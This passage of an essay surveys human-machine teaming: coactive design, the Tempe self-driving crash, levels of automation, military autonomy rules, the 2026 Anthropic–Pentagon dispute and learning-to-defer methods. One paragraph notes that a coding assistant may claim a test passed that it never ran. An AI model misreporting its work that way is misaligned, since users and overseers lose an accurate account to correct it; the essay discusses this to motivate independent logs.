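To support these relationships, designers have to provide three things:

- *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings.
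- *Predictability* means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- *Directability* means that each party can influence what the other does, by a command or by something milder such as a suggestion or a warning.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already asked for observability and directability. They counted the ability to see what a machine will do next as part of observability. All three requirements apply in both directions, so a machine may need to observe its operator. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so the designer aims to provide just enough for the relationships that the team will use.

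### Interdependence analysis

The main tool is a table. Its first columns break a task into subtasks, and the next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as perceiving an object or deciding on an action. The remaining columns come in sets, one for each way of dividing the roles. In each set, the first column gives a colour rating for the party that performs the subtask, and the others give ratings for the parties that could support it. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

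| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help if the subtask is to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity for it | Cannot help |

The designer then reads across the rows to find a performer who lacks a capacity that somebody else has, one whom somebody else could make more reliable, and work that either party can do.

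For example, Terrence Fong described a robot in 2001 that could avoid obstacles by itself but could not always tell which ones it could drive through. Robot and person would both be yellow in the row for that judgment. The person has to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask before it drives on (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

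An analysis of the test car in Tempe might look like the table below. The ratings are an illustration based on the NTSB's account of that night. Neither the agency nor Johnson and colleagues drew up such a table.

| Subtask | Capacity required | Performer | Supporter | What the design would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object ahead | Sensing in the dark | Car: green | Operator: red, since the sensors detected Herzberg before a person could have seen her | Nothing further |
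| Classify it | Recognising a person with a bicycle | Car: yellow | Operator: yellow | The operator can tell when the classification is unstable |
| Predict its path | Using earlier positions; expecting people to cross mid-block | Car: orange | Operator: orange | The operator can tell which path the car expects |
| Brake | Deciding in time; braking hard | Car: orange, because of the one-second pause and the limit on braking | Operator: orange | The car warns before it needs help, and the operator's pedal overrides the software |
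| Monitor the road and the software | Sustained attention | Operator: yellow | Car: red as built; yellow if it tracked the operator's gaze | The car can detect a long look away, then alert the operator or stop |

The last row reverses the roles, and three of the other rows depend on it. The car needed the operator's help to predict paths and to brake, but she could help only while she was paying attention, and the car did nothing to help her stay attentive. A display of classes and predicted paths would have nominally met two of the requirements, but it would not have helped an operator who was looking at a phone, and it might have given an attentive one another reason to look away from the road.

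A full analysis would also include the opposite division of roles, in which a person drives and the machine supports. The Volvo's own emergency braking system worked this way, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. A driver who has to steer has less chance to look down for 26 seconds, so this division would improve the row that the others depend on.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

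Johnson and colleagues applied the method in a 2013 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas through three tasks from an imagined disaster. In the first, the robot had to walk through mud, over hills and across debris. In the second, it had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. In the third, it had to get into a vehicle, drive along a road with obstacles and get out again. Each task had five versions that the teams had not seen, and teams had 30 minutes for each attempt. To encourage autonomous solutions, DARPA delayed all signals by at least half a second and limited the amount of data that teams could send.

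Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. The IHMC team, which included the method's developers, came first with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34. TRACLabs, in fourth place, used less bandwidth than IHMC and finished faster, but earned only 30 points. IHMC had accepted a bandwidth penalty so that its operator could take part.

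Its analysis of the hose task shows how the ratings guided decisions. With half a second of delay, the operator could do almost nothing to keep the robot balanced, so the engineers worked hard on a reliable walking program. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so they left that to him instead of writing a program for it. He placed a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used it to plan its steps. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly moved away from the image of the real one, and the operator could drag it back. A virtual arm turned red if the real arm could not reach the position the operator had chosen.

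The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip, and continuous playback gave the operator no chance to check it either. The engineers then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement before it happened. One misplaced hand still meant starting again, so in the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

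In the five hose runs, the team used 50 such scripts. Half ran without intervention, and in an average run the operator paused scripts nine times and corrected them seven times. Eight scripts failed, but the team recovered from every failure. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm, the most efficient control, but three of the five runs would have failed without the option of moving individual joints.

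The result is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. No equally skilled team worked without it, so its effect cannot be separated from those of talent, experience and the walking program. IHMC's and Worcester's robots each fell 12 times, while those of the other seven teams in the published results fell between 16 and 29 times. Better walking may therefore explain part of IHMC's lead over most teams. Johnson and colleagues also concede that a creative designer could have invented the same displays without their tables. The records of the scripts are more informative because they show why the operator was involved, but a pause or correction does not prove that a script would otherwise have failed.

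The ratings also go out of date. The team decided that no program would ever recognise the hose as reliably as a person, but they based that on the machine vision of 2013. Designers who apply the method now would have to rate that row again, and might well give the job to the machine.

### The National Academies' case

The National Academies committee endorsed this tradition in 2022 and cited coactive design as a method that treats interdependence as the starting point. The committee argues that a person and an AI system can meet the definition of a team when a complex task exceeds the capacity of either and their roles depend on each other. Designers can then draw on more than three decades of research into how teams communicate, adapt and back one another up. The committee adds that more capable machines need more coordination, and that being on a team does not give a machine the same authority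 or responsibility as a person. Critics dispute the word "teammate", but the requirements of coactive design do not depend on it.

The committee does not assume that a team will beat its members. In its judgement, this will happen only if people can

- understand and predict what the AI system does;
- trust it to an appropriate degree;
- make accurate decisions on the basis of what it tells them;
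- control it in time and in an appropriate way.

The first and last conditions correspond closely to predictability and directability. The other two concern the person's judgement, which an interface can support but cannot guarantee. The National Academies committee notes that the accuracy of an AI system's advice affects people's decisions, so people cannot judge that advice independently.

The National Academies committee describes an experiment that shows why a machine needs more than the ability to communicate. Two people and a computer program worked as a team to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could exchange messages with the people in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to keep asking, which delayed their work on targets. They then adapted to the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the team.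 The committee also reports that, in this research, such a program could model good coordination and subtly coach its human partners.

The committee proposes measuring timeliness by dividing the time a system takes to resolve its uncertainty by the time available for the decision, and says that this ratio should be much less than 1. In Tempe, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact, which left about 3.6 seconds for the decision. The software recognised that she was in the car's path 4.4 seconds after detection, so the ratio was about 1.2. Only 1.2 seconds then remained before impact, too late for the car or its operator to use the answer. In Uber's later simulation, the revised software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. If it also detected her at 5.6 seconds, the ratio falls to about 0.3.

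The National Academies committee that argues for teams also expects that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will not be good enough to work alone in many situations that are complicated and new. It cites their brittleness, limited perception, hidden biases and lack of a model of cause and effect. The committee thinks it highly unlikely that even future generations of AI will handle the unstructured problems of complex military tasks in the time available, because developers often cannot train a system under the real conditions of such tasks.

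These are expert judgements, and the committee labels the second one as such. Neither has a date or a measure of success, and machines could master a great many situations while "many" others remained out of reach. The committee also wrote before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use in late 2022. But its case for teams doesn't depend entirely on the forecast, because a machine that could act alone might still do better with help, which is the idea behind opportunistic interdependence.

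### Assistants built on language models

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, urged AI researchers to build teamwork into the capabilities they were already developing instead of adding it afterwards. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, surveyed the field and listed a shared understanding of the task and of each member's role among the main influences on team performance. They discuss a 2024 review of teams that include large pre-trained models, such as language models. They also cite an earlier review of 76 studies, mostly conducted in laboratories, of people working with autonomous machines.

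The three requirements apply readily to an assistant that uses a language model to carry out a long task. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix an error that affects a dozen files. If the assistant proposes a plan first and tells her before departing from it, she can predict what it will change. A running record of edited files and failed tests makes its progress observable. She can direct it if she can pause the work, change the plan or undo a step, much as the IHMC operator could with a script.

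A shared plan helps the programmer and the assistant coordinate, but it doesn't show that the work is correct, because the model that does the work also produces the plan and the account of its progress. The assistant may report that a test passed when it never ran the test. IHMC's display avoided a similar problem by showing the robot's estimate against the camera image, so the operator could see when they disagreed. A log of the commands and test results, kept by separate software, would serve the same purpose for the programmer.

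### Knowing when the machine is right

Interdependence analysis helps designers decide what each party should be able to see and change, but not whether the machine is right in a particular case. A yellow rating shows that a robot sometimes misjudges obstacles, but not which ones. Fong's robot asked for help when it was uncertain, so it would not have asked about a rock that it confidently mistook for something passable.

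Designers assign the ratings and may be mistaken. Path prediction is orange in the Tempe table because of weaknesses that the NTSB described after the accident. Engineers who had not recognised those weaknesses beforehand could have rated it green and concluded that the car needed no help predicting paths.

Defenders of the method can answer that designers never foresee every failure and should therefore make failures visible and recoverable. The hose task supports this. Eight scripts failed, but nobody had to predict which ones, because the operator could see that something had gone wrong and try another way. After driving off the road, the team was also able to back its vehicle away from a building, although the automated method of engaging reverse had failed.

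The answer works well for tasks that allow a second attempt. A simulated robot could fall 12 times and still win, and its operator had up to 30 minutes for each run. In Tempe, a visible failure would have come too late, because the car had 3.6 seconds to begin braking. In that time, either the software had to detect that its own reading was unreliable or an attentive operator had to see the danger without the software's help.

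## The view that people should command and machines should be tools

Supporters of this view would settle in advance that a person sets the goals, gives the orders and answers for the result, while a machine carries out the orders, however much of the work it does. Like the team designers, they are interested in displays and warnings, but they care more about who has authority. Their practical reason is that people may use a machine better if they know they are in charge of it. Their moral and legal reason is that a court can hold a person, but not a car, responsible for a death.

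### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The phrase "supervisory control" comes from factory work. The National Academies committee notes that Roethlisberger and Dickson used it in 1934 to describe how workers in a production team divided their roles. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank applied the idea to remotely operated underwater robots. Johnson and colleagues recount that Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet had the devices or the understanding to let a robot do such demanding work alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed that a person should give tasks to machines and monitor them, and they set out ten ways of dividing a decision between person and machine.

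The table below lists the ten levels in the condensed form that later researchers use. The right-hand column describes an invented example, a pump that gives a patient painkiller after surgery.

| Level | What the computer does | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The nurse works out the dose and gives it |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | Lists every permitted dose |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | Lists three doses |
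| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends one dose |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Gives the dose when the nurse presses "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Gives the dose after two minutes unless the nurse stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Gives the dose and sends the nurse a message |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | Gives the dose and keeps a record she can look up |
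| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | Sends a message only about doses it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Gives doses with no report and no way to intervene |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. If a nurse is busy with another patient, the dose waits for her approval at level 5, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects.

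Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gave each stage its own level of automation. The pump might measure the patient's breathing and calculate the risk of an overdose by itself, but only recommend a dose, which is level 4. Once the nurse agreed, it might deliver the dose without further help. Calling it just a level 4 pump would hide how much the nurse's decision depends on the pump's measurements and calculations.

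### What the levels leave out

Johnson and colleagues, who developed coactive design, argue that the levels are a poor guide to building a system in which people and machines depend on each other. They doubt that a higher level always gives the machine more power. At level 3, the pump narrows down the choice of doses. If it leaves out the safest dose and the nurse can't see the alternatives any other way, it has largely made the decision for her.

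A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how broadly someone defines the task. Cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, were fully autonomous at finding their way round the course, but they might have been far from autonomous at going out for groceries. Some entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous in the race but fully autonomous if the task was only to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task.

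Their most important objection is that a designer cannot move a piece of work from a person to a machine without changing the rest. Suppose the nurse used to visit the patient every hour to give the dose, and on those visits noticed whether he was pale or confused. If a pump takes over the dosing, the nurse loses those chances to notice, but no level on the scale reflects the loss. The scale also treats a task as a sequence of steps, whereas people and machines usually work at the same time. In the full version of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". That assumes someone is watching while the computer works, yet the original table contains no function for stopping it.

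Defenders can reply that this criticism applies mostly to how others used the levels. The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. He and Verplank had predicted that more capable computers would demand more of some human functions and make good interaction more necessary. The National Academies committee likewise says it is inaccurate to read the levels as a contest between human and machine control.

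Under this reply, the scale still works as a description, but it does not help designers work out what a supervisor needs. An interdependence table does that better. The levels are more useful for establishing who has to act before something irreversible happens, which matters to hospitals, courts and armies.

### Tool or teammate

Ben Shneiderman accepts much of the criticism of the ten levels but draws a different lesson from it. On a single scale, the person loses control as the machine gains it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he replaces the scale with a chart that has one axis for automation and another for human control. A bicycle gives its rider high control with little automation. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control when it inflates. A digital camera combines high automation with high control, because it sets focus and exposure while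 the photographer frames the scene, sees a preview and chooses when to shoot. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both wherever they can.

High automation and high control are easier to combine in a camera, whose user can inspect the result and try again, than in a system whose decisions are fast and final. The operator of the test car in Tempe could take over at any moment, but she had little control by the time she looked up. A designer who uses the chart therefore has to measure control by what a person can achieve in the time available. Otherwise the car, which was highly automated, would belong in the same corner as the camera.

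Shneiderman also thinks the word "teammate" does harm. In a 2021 article that the National Academies committee quotes, he asks whether designers can deliver a perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves its user's goals. Someone who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to notice when she is tired or to speak up when the plan is wrong, and is less likely to check for such problems herself than someone who thinks of it as an appliance.

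The committee grants that the argument has merit but keeps the word because it believes the word conveys interdependence without implying equal authority. It adds that current AI systems fall well short of being good teammates, and that the word reminds designers what they would have to achieve. It also points out that soldiers already work with dogs and birds, so team members need not be human.

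Shneiderman worries that users will misjudge what software can do, and the fact that dogs serve in armies doesn't answer that worry. The committee's own review gives him some support. It cites Wynne and Lyons (2018), who studied how far people see a machine as a teammate, and whose definition includes seeing it as altruistic and benevolent. If the word "teammate" encourages people to see software that way, it leads them to believe something that nobody has shown to be true.

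The National Academies committee reports general agreement among researchers, including Shneiderman, that a person should be in charge of the team. The two sides disagree more about whether to call the machine a teammate or a tool, so the remaining question is how the name affects users. The committee proposes an "over-promise rate", the share of situations in which a system does not do what people expected of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can handle 80 of 100 requests. If users who hear it called a teammate expect it to handle those 80 and another 15, the rate is 15%. If users who hear it called a tool expect only the 80, the rate is zero. Researchers could measure the effect by giving two groups the same software under different names and comparing what they expect of it and how often they check its work.

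### Who answers for the decision

Supporters of human command often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false on 26 September 1983. Lawless and colleagues write that he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a siren sounded and his screen flashed "Missile launch" five times. In later interviews, Petrov said he had never been certain the warning was false, but had reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with only five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he distrusted the warning system, which had recently entered service.

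His judgement drew on knowledge that the satellites did not have. But it is one case, famous because he was right, and an officer who dismisses alarms would also dismiss a real one. An example with invented numbers shows how little his success proves about human judgement in general. Suppose the chance of an attack on any one night is 1 in 100,000, the system always detects a real attack, and it raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

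0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

Someone who dismissed every such alarm without thinking would be right about 99 times in 100, and a computer could follow the same rule. Accuracy alone therefore cannot justify keeping a person in that role, but a person can be asked for reasons, refuse an order and stand trial.

All this requires the person to have real control. Boardman and Butcher, who wrote about AI for a NATO working group in 2019, describe *meaningful human control* as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence the system. The table compares Petrov's position with the Tempe operator's on Boardman and Butcher's five conditions. The assessments are illustrative and are not taken from Boardman and Butcher.

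| Condition | Petrov | The operator in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | He could contradict the screen | She could take over whenever she wished |
| Ability to affect the outcome | The duty officer passed his verdict up the chain | Touching the brake or wheel disengaged the software |
| Time | Minutes | About 1 second after she looked up; 2 to 4 seconds if she had been attentive |
| Understanding of the situation | He had an idea of what a real attack would look like | She was looking down for most of the last 6 seconds |
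| Ability to predict the system | He knew it was new and might be wrong | The software did not show that its classification was unstable or that it was suppressing action |

Like Petrov, she had the formal power to intervene, but she lacked most of what would have made that power useful. She and Uber were each partly responsible for this.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in such cases blame tends to fall on the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of a person who had only limited control. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had ordered a valve to close, but the operators took it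 to mean that the valve had closed. Many accounts nevertheless blamed them for the accident.

The legal aftermath in Tempe partly fits her argument. In 2019 a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had removed the second operator, neglected to review the videos and programmed the one-second pause, but it faced no criminal trial. It did settle with members of Herzberg's family.

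But the operator was partly at fault, because her job was to watch the road and she streamed a television show instead. Elish's argument is stronger as a warning about design. If a company puts a person in charge of a machine without giving her the means to control it, "human command" mainly determines who takes the blame. This warning counts against careless versions of the command view, but it also gives the view's supporters a reason to insist on all five conditions.

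### What the rules require

The best-known rule on human judgement over weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with controls that trained operators can readily understand. As the National Academies committee explains, the requirement for human judgement does not mean control in real time, and a person can meet it by helping to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

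The directive also requires senior officials to review weapons that are not exempt, in two rounds (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the system, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department must notify Congress of any waiver, report any change to the directive within 30 days, and report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

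These procedural duties are substantial, but "appropriate" has no fixed measure. The phrase does not specify how many targets one approval may cover, how long the approval lasts or what the commander must know before giving it.

The procedure may also have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

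Military doctrine was already moving in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. They contrast current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with future ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from level 5 to level 6 or higher, where a weapon can act if nobody stops it. The document adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future, because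 the official was describing present practice.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but Article 14 is the most detailed general law on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Their makers must design them so that the people who oversee them can

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of failure;
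- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Organisations that use such systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. This comes close to Boardman and Butcher's conditions, but Article 14 does not say how much time the overseer must have, and a stop button is of little use to someone without enough time to use it. The article also requires overseers to have these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so makers and regulators have to decide how much is enough.

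Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until they apply, there will be little evidence of how regulators interpret the article.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under a United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 they adopted guiding principles, one of which is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The principles are not binding and do not specify what a person must do to keep that responsibility. States later asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement by the convention's review conference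 in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a rule that most others want.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, came into dispute over who sets the limits. Defense One (2026) reports that in January the department's new AI strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

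Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards do not exist. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department did not accept. He also accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says that Anthropic has never objected to particular operations.

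The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had stated its position in a social media post earlier that day. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*, he said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. His central objection, quoted in Salcedo's (2026) *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, was that the department "will not let any company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

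Neither side gave way, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a letter the company received on 4 March. Courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. But the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to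 rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Both sides make points that supporters of the command view must take seriously. Commanders need to predict what a system will do, which is harder if a model might refuse a task during an operation. But "all lawful purposes" restricts the department only as far as the law does. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a review, and the department can waive the review or rewrite the directive. Tests could support or refute Amodei's claim about reliability, but he gives no error rates in his statement, and Parnell does not address the claim in his published remarks.

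Their public positions on weapons sound similar partly because the terms are loosely defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. For example, a soldier might launch a drone over a chosen area, where it finds and attacks vehicles without further human approval. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive because nobody intervenes after activation. Parnell's statement might not rule it out, since the soldier's launch is a form of human involvement. Amodei's exception covers weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and attack of targets. The drone automates both, but it is debatable whether the soldier's launch keeps a human in the loop.

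## The view that machines should learn when to ask people

Supporters of human command settle in advance which decisions belong to a person. Other researchers would have the machine sort decisions case by case, estimating how likely it is to be wrong and passing to a person the cases they would handle better. Much of this work is mathematical, and the formulas are short enough that the assumptions behind each proposal are easy to see.

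### Refusing, waiting and asking

Chow, who worked on machines that read characters, gave the classic version in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). His machine may refuse to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that his model gives one penalty for a wrong answer and another for a refusal, and that the machine should refuse when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 for misreading a letter and 0.1 for refusing. If the machine gives "O" a probability of 93% and "Q" 7%, answering "O" has an expected penalty of 0.07, so it answers. If the probabilities are 85% and 15%, the expected penalty is 0.15, so it refuses.

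When the penalty for refusing is higher, the machine refuses less often and makes more errors, and Chow worked out how the two rates are related. His rule is best only if the machine's probabilities are right. It also sets the same penalty for every refusal, however well somebody else then reads the letter.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied similar reasoning to office software. His program, LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if she wants the appointment and another if she does not, as in this invented example:

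| LookOut's action | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The expected value of doing nothing is 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p), which is 1 − 0.8p. Asking is worth 0.8 whatever she wants, and opening the calendar is worth 0.2 + 0.8p. LookOut should do nothing if p is below 0.25, ask if p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act if p is above 0.75. Interruptions are worse when the user is absorbed in other work. If that lowers the value of an unwanted question to 0.6 and of opening the calendar when she doesn't want it to 0, the threshold for asking rises to 0.40, while the threshold for acting stays at 0.75. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, so that LookOut could wait about that long before offering help.

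LookOut asked users what they wanted, which people seldom get wrong. But a doctor may well misread a difficult scan that a machine passes to her, so the machine also has to account for her errors.

### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a machine that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The machine is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the machine's uncertain answer. The machine should also pass on more cases of the kinds the doctor knows well.

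Their method, *learning to defer*, trains the machine to reduce the errors of the whole system:

total loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (machine's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (person's loss on case i)],

where sᵢ is 1 if the machine passes on case i and 0 if it decides the case itself. Training adjusts both the machine's answers and its choices of s. If the person's loss is the same in every case, the formula reduces to the older approach with a fixed price for refusals.

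Madras and his co-authors had difficulty obtaining data on real decisions, so they simulated the person with a second classifier that had extra information. One test was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers reversed about 30% of the simulated person's predictions about younger defendants at random, which made that person less accurate overall than the machine. The best combined systems were still more accurate than either alone. These systems referred more cases involving older defendants to the simulated person, who was reliable on them.

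Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule is when all mistakes cost the same. The machine should choose its most probable answer, and should defer if the person is more likely than that answer to be right. They add that a cost for consulting the person is easy to include. The rule for a case x is then to defer when

P(machine wrong | x) > P(person wrong | x) + c(x),

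where c(x) is the cost of asking, measured in mistakes. Suppose the machine has a 0.20 probability of error, the person 0.10, and asking costs 0.05. Deferring costs 0.15 in total, which is less than 0.20, so the machine defers. Over 100 such cases it would replace 20 expected mistakes with 10, plus consultations that cost as much as another 5. If the person's probability of error were 0.18, deferring would cost 0.23 and the machine should decide. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general cost, in which designers can also change the weight of the person's mistakes.

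A simple way to apply the rule is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes the machine's capacity. A simple model may not be able to learn two groups of cases at once. If the person already handles one group well, the model should focus on the other, but it will not if engineers train it to decide every case. In 200 trials with artificial data, the best version of joint training made the whole system 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than separate training.

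They also tested the method on small photographs, with a simulated annotator based on about fifty people's labels for each picture. The annotator was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the system reached 96.3%, and the machine labelled 52% of the pictures itself with 99.2% accuracy. With separate training, the system reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. The gain in accuracy from joint training is small, but the annotator had to label only about half the pictures.

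Another of their experiments shows that deferral can make a system less fair. The system flagged hateful or offensive tweets, and discrimination was measured by how much more often it flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. This difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated person who was about equally accurate on both groups. When the system deferred by comparing confidence, the difference rose to 0.449. The machine may have passed its doubtful cases from one group to the person, who corrected them, but kept the mistakes it made with high confidence about the other group. Engineers therefore need to test the whole system for fairness, even if each part looks acceptable.

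The method also needs records of past human decisions, ideally made by the same person who will receive the new cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work on missing records, distributing the workload and experts who vary.

### A robot that asks which bowl

In learning to defer, the machine has to estimate probabilities of error. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that works even if the machine's confidence is badly wrong. For example, if someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which one to use.

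A language model first writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the robot uses *conformal prediction* instead of simply taking the highest score. This method uses past cases to set a cutoff, and the robot may ignore any option that scores below it.

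Suppose the robot's users want it to succeed in 85% of tasks. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the correct action in each. For each scenario, they subtract the model's score for the correct action from 1. They then take the 341st smallest of the 400 results, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If this result is 0.8 (an invented figure), the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85 and every other option scores below 0.2, it goes ahead without asking.

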